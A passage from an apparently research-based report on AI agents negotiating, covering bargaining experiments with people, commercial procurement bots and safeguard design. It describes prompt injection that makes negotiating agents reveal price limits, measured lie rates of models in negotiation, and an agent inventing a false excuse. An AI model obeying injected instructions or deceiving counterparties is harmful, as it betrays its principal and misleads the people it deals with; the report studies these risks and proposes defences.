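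Suppose the car buyer's agent has every advantage bargaining theory recognizes. It can wait for weeks, another dealer has offered it an equally good car for $8,500, and the seller knows neither fact. These advantages help only if the agent uses them to decide what to offer and when to refuse. If the seller's text makes the agent reveal its price limit and pay that much, the buyer gets the same bad deal a desperate buyer would. The theory assumes that each party chooses the action that best serves its interests, and an agent under prompt injection no longer does.

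Schelling's commitment tactic is also hard to resist, but it works only on a party that understands its situation. A party that expects such tactics can commit first or become known for refusing. Neither response helps an agent that will carry out an instruction hidden in a message.

There is some truth in the view that injection is just another lie, this time about who is speaking, and that a better reasoner would see through it. A fake order loses its authority once the agent recognizes that it came from the seller, whereas a false award might still impress an agent that knows the restaurant wrote it. Injection and ordinary lying are also hard to tell apart in practice. An agent that avoids a restaurant after reading the false emergency alert may have obeyed the alert or simply believed it.

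But distinguishing an injected instruction from an attempt to persuade is a different skill from bargaining. A crude program that reads only the price field of each proposal negotiates poorly, but it can't follow an injected instruction. GPT-4o-mini can discuss outside options and concessions fluently, yet it revealed its planned offers when the other side asked in the right format. An agent could become much better at planning its offers and remain just as vulnerable to injected instructions.

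Injection is also easier to repeat than most lies. A seller who invents a rival bid has to pick a figure that suits each buyer, while Inject+Voss was prompted to send the same text to every opponent, whatever they were negotiating over. Those opponents all ran on one model, so they were likely to share weaknesses. Firms that buy their negotiating agents from the same few providers could have the same problem.

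## People who bargain with or through AI

People have different weaknesses from software agents. They may trust a price because a computer produced it, or give in because the other side sounds sure, but a hidden instruction that takes over an agent has no effect on them. People also turn down money when an offer seems unfair, which leaves them poorer but makes them harder to exploit. Experiments with human subjects have found some of these habits, though most were not designed to test whether an AI can exploit a person.

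### A three-stage game against GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people, mostly students, bargain over how to divide 100 points at the University of Osaka in March 2026. The game is a three-stage version of Rubinstein's alternating offers. The first player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, the second player makes a counteroffer. If the first player rejects that, the first player makes a final offer, and if the second player rejects that too, both get nothing. The first player's points fall to 60% of their original value in the second stage and 36% in the third. The second player's points fall to 40% and then 16%.

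The benchmark comes from working backward from the last stage. There, a second player who cares only about points would accept almost nothing, so the first player can expect nearly 100 points, worth 36. In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36), which leaves 40, worth 16. The first player should therefore open by offering about 16 points and keeping 84.

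Each participant played ten rounds, switching roles at random, and earned 40 yen per point for one randomly chosen round. The 26 people in one group bargained with each other. A second group knew that they faced GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and that nobody would be paid for the model's points. In the third group, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid for the points an AI agent had earned from someone else, instead of for their own. The instructions didn't say outright that another participant could be paid for the AI's points, but 24 of the 26 said afterwards that they knew.

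| | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average points for a person who went first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

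People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, and those who went first earned about five points more against it than against another person. They didn't become more generous when the model's points could earn someone money. Almost nobody in any group offered as little as 16.

#### Refusing an offer at a loss

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. A person could not gain by rejecting this offer, because even all 100 points in the second stage would be worth only 40. When nobody would receive the model's points, people still rejected about one in seven of its offers below 50. In all 18 rejections, their counteroffer would have left them with less than the offer they had rejected.

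When the model's points could pay another participant, people rejected only three opening offers. If a refusal is partly a punishment, it makes sense that people refuse less often when it might cost a bystander money. The payment rule also made people's own points count only half the time, but that doesn't explain the drop in refusals, because it should have reduced what people expected to lose by refusing. The difference persists in an analysis that accounts for each person making several decisions.

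A firm could exploit this by reminding customers that its agent works for a person. A customer might find a low offer easier to accept if the agent says, "My owner needs the money." Even a true reminder would be manipulation if it works through guilt.

#### Beliefs before and after

Before playing, people about to face GPT-5.4 predicted much the same opening offers as people about to face each other. Those facing the model expected bargaining to take slightly longer, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants in the AI groups overestimated how generous both people and the model would be.

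Afterwards, people who had faced GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment than people who had faced each other. They were also less likely to say they had punished unfair offers. Slightly more of them said they had tested how little the other side would accept, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

People accepted more offers as they gained experience. In the last five rounds, they accepted nearly all of GPT-5.4's low offers but were significantly less willing to accept low offers from other people. Fu and colleagues suggest that people see a low offer from a person as deliberate and one from a model as less blameworthy. This fits the earlier finding that people resist an extortionate program less when they know it is a program and have time to learn. People may therefore accept unequal offers from an openly artificial agent when they would reject the same offers from a human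 negotiator.

#### How GPT-5.4 played

The model did little to exploit anyone. It made nearly everyone the same offer, could not send messages and had no memory of earlier rounds. Its prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible, but no advice on strategy.

It also lost points by rejecting reasonable offers. In separate runs of the same prompt, it accepted an offer of 30 points only 62% of the time. When it rejected the offer, it usually proposed to keep 40 points for itself, which would be worth 16 after the delay, less than the 30 it had turned down.

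In one of these runs, GPT-5.4 correctly explained that the second player should accept anything from 17 points up, and then offered 40. The higher offer may have been good judgment, since people often reject very low offers, or it may have been a habit. Because the model hardly ever offered participants less than 40, the experiment can't show whether offering 30 would have earned it more. A company could find out by tuning its agent, and Fu and colleagues list their untuned prompt among the study's limits.

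### Why proposals that fail can still pay

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in a trading game. The Bayesian agents are programs that assign probabilities to the values other players might place on their chips, and update those probabilities as they learn more.

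*Choose Your Agent* later tested AI assistance in this same game. Three players hold colored chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and each knows only their own values. On every turn, one player proposes a swap and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the proposer trades with one of them at random. After nine turns, each player keeps whatever value they have gained.

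The Bayesian agents earned the most even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals, probably because a proposal's value depends on the gain as well as the chance of success. Suppose a bold swap would gain the proposer $3, and each of the other two players has a 30% chance of accepting it. At least one accepts 51% of the time, so the proposal is worth $1.53 on average. If a cautious swap would gain $1 and each player has an 80% chance of accepting it, the proposal succeeds 96% of the time but is worth only $0.96 on average.

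Rejection also does little harm to the proposer in this game, who keeps the same chips and can propose again on their next turn. In the car sale, an aggressive offer may send the buyer to another dealer for good.

Rejections can help a Bayesian agent learn what another player values. Suppose the agent thinks a player is equally likely to value green chips highly or not. A player who values them highly would reject a certain offer 80% of the time, and one who doesn't would reject it 20% of the time. After a rejection, the agent raises its estimate of the probability that this player values green chips highly from 50% to 80%, and it can adjust its next proposal.

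People and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, but in different ways. The models made cautious, conceding proposals that other models usually accepted. People proposed trades they considered fair, such as swapping chips one for one, and were rejected more often. Replacing a human negotiator with a model could therefore change how a firm bargains, even if total gains are similar. People and models didn't play each other, so the results don't show how a conceding model would fare against a person who noticed the habit.

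A Bayesian agent that played this way against people would come close to strategic exploitation. But a large swap can make both players better off, so high earnings alone don't show that anyone lost.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

People can also use an AI agent on their own side. In *Choose Your Agent*, groups of three played the chip game with access to one form of help at a time, each based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues compared these groups with the human-only groups from the previous experiment, which had captured 53.7% of the possible surplus.

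| Form of help | Players who preferred it | Share of proposals made with AI | Change in group surplus, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, which proposes a move | 44% | 55% | +0.6 |
| Coach, which comments on a draft | 15% | 43% | +2.6 |
| Delegate, which acts alone | 19% | 49% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. Players who liked the advisor often said it left them in control. One player who wanted no help wrote, "I don't trust AI bots".

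Only the delegate's gain looks larger than chance would produce (*p* = 0.033). But the researchers made three comparisons, which made a lucky result more likely, and a standard correction for this raises *p* to 0.10. In addition, the human-only groups played in an earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of players may have affected the comparison.

The same model powered all three forms, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to what people did with its suggestions. Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% changed their own proposal after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's proposal, players kept their first choice 96% of the time, whatever the coach recommended.

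Time pressure may explain some of this. Players had only 60 seconds for a proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer, which left them less time to read its advice. The delegate acted for the players, so they had no advice to read. An advisor might do better in a negotiation that lasts for days.

#### What happened to the others at the table

The earlier finding that players without AI help gained when others delegated is also uncertain. In games with the delegate, players who made every proposal themselves earned 21.6% more than the human-only average, but after correction, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

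These players had also chosen not to delegate, and people who make that choice may be better traders. The games with the advisor had about as many successful AI-assisted trades as the games with delegation, and the trades were of similar quality. If good AI proposals raised everyone's earnings, players who didn't use the advisor should have gained too, but they earned no more than usual.

Still, the delegate did not appear to enrich its users at other players' expense. Players who never used it for proposals gained slightly more on average than those who did. But the analysis of individual trades measures the total gain, not how the two traders split it, so it could miss some lopsided trades. The researchers also hid who was using AI, and the Osaka results suggest that people might have made less generous offers if they had known.

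### GPT-5 against business students

Most real negotiations involve conversation, which the Osaka game left out. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students taking negotiation courses at an elite American business school exchanged free-form messages with GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

In the first task, students sold a small apartment property to GPT-5, and only the price was negotiable. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. A buyer who took the same share in the used-car sale would pay about $8,794 instead of $9,000.

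The second task was a job contract with seven terms, including salary, location and vacation. The students had just received extra teaching on negotiations with several terms. They took 53.8% of the surplus across 40 deals, but this advantage could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). The extra teaching may have helped them, but the two tasks differed in too many other ways to tell.

#### A partial test of strategy

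In the property sale, a basic version of GPT-5 received only the ordinary instructions. A second version also had a module that tracked what the student seemed to want and another that planned goals and tactics for each round.

This comes close to testing whether reading and planning give an agent a larger share. Both versions took more than half of the surplus. The version with the extra modules took slightly more, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.21). GPT-5's advantage therefore didn't depend on the modules, although the basic version may have done some of the same reasoning without them.

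A more serious limit is that the students were always the sellers and never sold to other students. A human buyer might also have taken 60%, for example because the case materials made sellers cautious. The sample also excludes negotiations that ended without a deal, about 8% of the total. The students bargained for course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery, so a bad price mattered much less to them than it would to someone selling a real building.

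#### Value, honesty and reputation

*PieArena* also measures how much value negotiators create together. When negotiating another job contract, 23 pairs of students captured an average of 87.4% of the largest possible surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 captured 96.0%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80.0%. With the extra modules, Claude's figure rose to 90.3%, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

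The honesty and reputation scores come from negotiations between models, so they don't show whether GPT-5 lied to the students. Across the three cases used for these contests, the estimated lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lies were often more common when the models negotiated only the price. For example, the rate for o4-mini-high was 6.4% with several terms and 46.8% with price alone. A seller negotiating only the price has little to say except claims about costs, urgency and rival offers, which the buyer usually can't check.

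Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the surplus, but the link was weak. The gap in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to a difference of less than one percentage point in that share.

A better reputation, by contrast, went with a smaller share. A lead of 0.1 over the opponent, about the gap between the best and worst models, went with a share about 2.3 points smaller. This correlation doesn't show that a good reputation reduces a model's share, because a model may earn a good reputation by conceding or lose it by bargaining hard. The reputation score is a judgment of how a model behaved and doesn't measure whether anyone refused to deal with it again.

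### Persuasion and bargaining

The students' conversations with GPT-5 raise the question of whether a persuasive model is also a dangerous bargainer. Persuasion changes what people believe or want, but a bargainer can gain without it, by waiting, having a better alternative or committing to a price. Persuasion also may not get a seller a higher price, because a car buyer who believes all the seller's praise may still have only $10,000 to spend.

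Persuasion can also do harm that an ordinary bargaining experiment would miss. Suppose the seller's agent persuades the buyer that a car worth $10,000 to him is worth $10,500. If he pays $10,200, he loses $200 but thinks he has gained $300. The agent has raised the buyer's reservation price instead of taking a larger share of the original surplus.

In *PieArena* and the chip game, the researchers told people what each outcome was worth to them, so a persuasive model could mislead them about the other side but couldn't change how much they should value the deal. Persuasion studies test whether a model can change someone's opinion or get them to give to a charity, but not whether it can find a seller's limit or stop conceding at the right time.

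Fu and colleagues describe two other experiments that suggest how software might gain an advantage over people. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm proposed the price, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. A seller could exploit this by having software present an inflated price as a calculation. Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who bought from language-model suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those between people. But the suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, so the models could gain an advantage without free conversation.

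### What would show that an AI exploited a person

None of these experiments shows strategic exploitation of a person. In Osaka, GPT-5.4 made almost everyone the same offer, so it can't have based its offers on what it inferred about them. The chip games measured how much players earned but didn't trace one player's loss to what another had inferred. GPT-5 did take more than half of the surplus when bargaining with students, but there was no human buyer for comparison, so we can't tell whether it found a weakness in them or just had the easier role.

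A better experiment would vary what the agent can learn about a person. People would sell the same item to the same agent, which would always open at the same price. Half of the sellers, chosen at random, would have a hidden reason to hurry, such as a bonus that shrinks with each round. The agent would read everything written by half of the hurried sellers and half of the others, and would see only the price offers from the rest.

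If the agent exploits what it learns from the conversation, it should get lower prices from hurried sellers than from patient ones, and the gap should be larger when it can read their messages. A merely stubborn agent might also get lower prices from hurried sellers, since they have more to lose by waiting, but reading the messages wouldn't widen the gap. Comparing the agent with human buyers would show whether it does this better than a person. To find out how much of the gain depends on lies, the researchers could repeat the experiment with an agent that may keep secrets but not make false statements.

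Studies should include failed deals in their results and pay sellers real money. Asking sellers afterwards whether they felt cheated would not be enough, because a trial with real goods suggests that people may not notice a worse deal.

The experiment would also need many more people than most of these studies had. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is

deals per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

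If sellers' shares vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study needs 256 deals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. The test of GPT-5's extra modules had 34. Comparing the gap between hurried and patient sellers across two conditions would take even more deals, because each of the four averages adds uncertainty.

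## Trials with real goods, and commercial use

In most experiments so far, researchers set each side's value for each item or outcome and put the figures in the instructions. People's own belongings don't come with such figures, so an agent has to find out what its principal wants, and researchers usually have to compare prices because they can't observe the surplus. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in such goods that the company ran among its staff in December 2025.

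### Four markets in one office

The 69 participants all worked in the company's San Francisco office. Each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The instructions for Claude as their agent were based on these answers. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

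The agents traded in Slack, a workplace chat program. Software picked an agent at random for each turn, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had no fixed procedure for haggling and couldn't consult their principals once trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one's deals would be carried out. After they had answered a survey, the company revealed that it was one of the all-Opus markets, and people brought in their belongings and exchanged them. Agents in that market had made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in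 total, from more than 500 listed items.

The comparison between the two models therefore comes from markets in which no goods changed hands. However, the agents had the same instructions as in the real market, and each person's model was assigned at random, so people with more desirable things to sell were no more likely to get Opus.

### What the stronger model gained

The table shows how much better participants did with Opus than with Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

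| Measure | Advantage of Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its principal about an eighth of the mean price on each deal. Participants in the real market averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, someone represented by Haiku would have lost about $14 through worse prices and missed some deals.

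The price estimates rely on 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, which allows comparison of the same item with different agents. The same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

In the ruby sale, the two sellers' asking prices differed by $20 before any haggling. A buyer who got the ruby for $35 gained from Haiku's poor pricing without needing a strategy, though this still counts as exploitation in the broad sense used here. Similarly, in the simulated shopping study, a weak seller gave nearly everyone a large discount.

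Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, perhaps because the two groups of buyers bought different things. The estimates based on repeat sales are more reliable.

Even those estimates may overstate how well Opus bargained, because the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus was better at finding the person who most wanted the ruby, its higher price came partly from searching. The principal earns the same either way, but finding a keener buyer increases the total surplus, while persuading a given buyer to pay more only shifts surplus from buyer to seller. The two extra deals are also ambiguous, because Opus may have found trades that nobody else would have made, or it may have beaten Haiku agents to the same goods.

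### What participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, by 0.217 points on another seven-point scale, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.378).

The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

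Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, but the survey was too small to establish this. With 28 people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant. If 65% of people really preferred what Opus got them, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. The fairness averages can also hide unfair deals, because deals that look unfair to the seller cancel out deals that look unfair to the buyer.

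However, these participants had more information than a real customer would. They saw the results of all four markets before answering, so they could compare what their own things had sold for in each. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 would normally never learn that another agent could have sold it for $65.

Some participants may also have noticed the lower prices but not minded, because they cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. Either way, a company that relies on satisfaction surveys to judge how well its agents serve customers could miss a real loss.

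### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted their agent to be nice to coworkers, while others wanted it to be tough. One told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more. After accounting for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could be chance (*p* = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also be chance (*p* = 0.778), and aggressive sellers were not clearly more or less likely to sell.

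This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models because participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a tough agent may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant told his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it begged for a bike that would "turn everything around for this poor, tired cowboy." An appeal to pity can be manipulative, but this one was too obviously an act to fool anyone.

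Another agent was arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog when it apologized for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse gained it nothing, but an agent with the same habit might invent a deadline or a rival offer, which could lead the other side to lower its price.

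### Trading books for people with unknown tastes

One agent in the office market bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The seller did nothing wrong, and better bargaining would not have made the purchase useful. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment published in September, suggests that agents lose more value by not knowing what their principals want than by trading badly.

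Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes a trial in which 201 employees in six offices had AI agents trade books for them. Each employee brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then haggled with each other on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

To test how well the agents understood their principals, Anthropic had participants rank ten books and compared their rankings with the agents'. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The company considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But an agent that misjudges a pair could swap a thriller for a history book its principal would enjoy less, while counting the trade as a gain.

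Anthropic found that the agents traded well once trading began, and it attributes most of the market's shortfall to the agents' lack of information about the people they represented. A trade can therefore disappoint the people on both sides even if neither agent exploited the other.

#### Ruthless agents and stronger agents

Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone got a book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents. Cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a book they ranked lower.

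The book swap is better evidence about instructions than the office market, because the company set the instructions instead of letting participants choose them. But its results may not apply to a car sale, because most of the gain in a book swap comes from matching each book to someone who wants it, and there is no price for a ruthless agent to push up.

The scores also depend on Claude's ranking of the books, according to Clubic. They therefore measure how well an agent did by Claude's estimate of what its reader wanted. Those estimates were often wrong, so readers probably gained less than 0.12 from having a stronger agent.

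### How far the two experiments reach

In both experiments, the volunteers came from one company, and that company's models negotiated for both sides. The stakes were low, and participants knew they would see each other again at work. Anthropic says it did not make the first market especially competitive or adversarial. The agents could still have gained from bluffing about their limits, but nobody had much reason to encourage it. A company that sells both models has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth using, so an outside replication would be valuable.

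The experiments confirm that a capability gap can affect prices when agents sell people's real belongings, as it did in simulations. The size of the effect on prices may differ, though. In the simulated shopping study, buyers with a weak agent paid only 1% to 2% more, while the difference here was about an eighth of the average price. This may be because both agents in the simulation saw a retail price, while a broken bike or a lab-grown ruby from a colleague has no obvious starting price. Newer models have also overtaken Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the results don't show whether the gap between today's models is larger or smaller.

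### Supplier negotiations at large companies

Companies were using AI agents to bargain with people years before these experiments. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart instead used a chatbot that negotiates by text with suppliers' human representatives.

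The chatbot came from Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand got the idea while studying under Chris Voss and others at Harvard (Fortune, 2021). Voss's advice also inspired the stalling tactic of Inject+Voss in the MIT competition. He says his methods rest on psychology and so work as long as the other side is human.

In 2023, the system was much more limited than a language model negotiating freely. Mary Lacity, a University of Arkansas professor who studied it, said it "will not generate options beyond what the buyer deems acceptable" (quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*). A supplier therefore could not talk it into paying above its limit, unlike the shopping agents that went over budget in simulations. Pactum (2026) advertises agents that negotiate autonomously within a client's policies and produce results the client can audit.

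Firms differ in how much of a negotiation they leave to software. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. The telecom companies Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.

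MIT CTL adds that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier. If the system was learning the lowest price each supplier would accept, this would be a step toward strategic exploitation. But suppliers may have become more comfortable with the system, or prices may have been falling anyway.

#### Who reports the savings

The most precise figures come from the vendor, Pactum, which says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. Pactum also makes several claims about the results.

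| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers approached, with average savings of 3% | Pactum, quoted by Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
| More than 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell, with payment terms improved by 10% | Pactum |
| 90% of suppliers called it their easiest negotiation ever | Pactum |

None of these figures is an independent measurement of how well the software bargains. The Harvard Business Review article is not fully independent either, since two of its four authors worked for Walmart, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette notes. MIT CTL, a research center at MIT, is more independent than a vendor. It reports that Vodafone made significant savings while keeping its service quality high, but readers still need to know the baseline for those savings. If nobody had negotiated with a supplier before, savings of 3% may show only that suppliers offer better terms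 when asked. To find out whether software does better than a human buyer, a company could randomly assign similar suppliers to one or the other.

The figures also measure the buyer's gain but not the supplier's loss. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports Pactum's statement that Walmart used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, so that Walmart pays them later. Suppose a supplier that borrows at 12% a year has to wait 30 more days for $100,000. The delay costs it nearly $1,000 in interest. A retailer that borrows at 4% gains only about $330, so together they lose about $660.

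The opposite trade would benefit both sides. If the retailer pays 30 days sooner in return for a $600 discount, it gains about $270 and the supplier gains nearly $390. Lacity says the software can make this kind of exchange. Readers therefore can't tell from a report of better terms for the buyer whether the agent created value, moved it from one side to the other or destroyed some of it.

Suppliers' opinions aren't conclusive evidence either. A supplier can find a negotiation easy and still get a bad price, and in the office market, fairness ratings barely differed between the two models even though prices did.

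MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers who want to win a company's business often fear that it is using automated negotiations merely to put pressure on its current suppliers. If so, the buyer would be using the newcomer's bid as an outside option that it never intended to take. The bid would be real, but the current supplier might wrongly believe that the buyer was ready to switch. Automation makes this tactic easy, since Pactum claims that its software can negotiate with up to 2,000 suppliers at once. The suspicion is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any company has done this.

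### Agents that haggle for consumers

In the United States, personal agents now negotiate their users' bills with customer service departments, according to Clubic. In theory, their patience should help, because an agent can easily wait on hold for hours, while a customer calling an internet provider may accept a poor offer just to end the call. But the agent still has to guess how large a discount the provider can afford, which the provider already knows.

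The new consumer agents mostly do ordinary shopping. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* describes OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Duet, previewed in October. Walmart plans to let customers approve each purchase or give an agent a spending limit, such as $50. A $50 limit wouldn't stop an agent from paying $45 for something worth $30.

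The advertising agency Dentsu tested Dot and Muse with real money around Black Friday, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. The agents placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64 at large retailers. When the instructions didn't name a brand, Muse considered only one brand in eight of ten cases, and Dot considered fewer than two on average. An agent that considers only one product has no alternative to bargain with, even if it haggles well. Similarly, agents in the simulated marketplace tended to take the first proposal they received.

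Sellers can also limit a shopping agent's choices by blocking it from their sites, which can prevent it from using their prices to get a better deal elsewhere. One retailer in Dentsu's test blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, and Amazon bars outside shopping agents from its site.

Access to the agents is unequal too. OpenAI offers Dots only to subscribers on certain paid plans, and Meta charges people who use Muse beyond a free allowance, according to Clubic. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, thinks such agents could help people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator. She also warns that they could widen inequalities if wealthier people get the best ones first.

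### Whether a deployed agent has manipulated anyone

None of these accounts of supplier negotiations and consumer agents documents a deployed agent manipulating its counterparty, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Many of the accounts rely on vendors or their clients, who have little reason to publicize manipulation. A supplier who hears that a competitor has offered a lower price usually can't check the claim, and the buyer holds the records that would show whether it was true.

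People have manipulated agents in trials with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of Claude, where employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes and other products at a substantial loss. In another trial, Wall Street Journal staff talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

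The two cases show that an agent in charge of real goods can lose money to people who simply keep talking to it. Those customers may have been more interested in testing the agent than in getting a bargain, so it's unclear how often ordinary shoppers would try the same thing. A price floor the agent couldn't change would have prevented both losses.

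## Safeguards and legal limits for deployed negotiators

A price floor stops an agent from selling at a loss, but it can't detect a fake rival bid or offset the advantage of a stronger model on the other side. Different harms need different safeguards, and most safeguards require the principal to give up some deals, time or privacy.

### Leaks and injected instructions

Most agents in the experiments had their reservation price in the prompt, so an injected instruction or a simple question about their budget could get them to reveal it. A safer design splits the agent into an ordinary program and a language model. The program stores the car seller's $8,000 limit, decides each offer and passes only that offer to the model, which writes the message. If the buyer sends the fake system instruction from the MIT competition, the model can't reveal the limit or the planned offers because it doesn't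 have them.

The split makes the agent less flexible. The model can't decide whether to include the winter tires without querying the pricing program, and the program's answers may reveal the limit. Suppose the buyer knows only that the limit is between $7,000 and $11,000, and the seller's agent truthfully answers questions like "Would you accept $9,000?" Each answer halves the range, so six questions narrow it to about $63. Even if each question counts as a binding offer, the buyer can start at $7,000 and go up by $50 until the program accepts. To prevent this, the program has to refuse some offers above its limit, which risks losing a deal.

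#### Limits in code

Before a sale becomes final, ordinary code should also block any price below the $8,000 limit, whatever the model has agreed to. The code should read the price from a fixed field, because extracting it from the conversation is unreliable. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that their software recorded three of 30 free-form negotiations as failures, although two of those three had ended in agreement. In an auction experiment, it took the first number in a model's answer as the bid when the real bid came last.

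A floor at the true limit prevents a loss but doesn't protect the surplus. If the buyer can talk the agent into anything, the car sells for $8,000 and the seller gains nothing. The seller can set a higher floor, *F*. If the buyer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $7,000 to $11,000, and every sale takes place at the floor, the seller's expected gain is

(*F* − 8,000) × (11,000 − *F*)/4,000

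The seller's expected profit peaks at about $563, with a floor of $9,500. The same seller expected $500 in the sealed-offer game, so even a completely gullible agent can do well with a good floor. In effect, the seller has switched to a fixed price. This only works if buyers believe the floor is firm, and the seller loses half of the buyers who would have paid more than $8,000.

Contracts with many terms are harder to protect. A buyer who can't get the price below $9,500 may ask for free tires and a longer warranty instead, so the code needs a value for every term. The principal has to supply those values, but agents in the book-trading experiment learned little about their principals' tastes from a five-minute chat.

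#### Approval by the principal

A person can catch mistakes that a price check misses, such as buying a snowboard the principal already owns. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, discusses a hypothetical agent that negotiates offers and switches providers for a consumer. The CMA recommends mandatory confirmation for the agent's high-risk actions.

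But approval takes attention. According to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A principal therefore needs a threshold, and reviewing a purchase is worthwhile if

price × share of the price that a review would save > cost of the review

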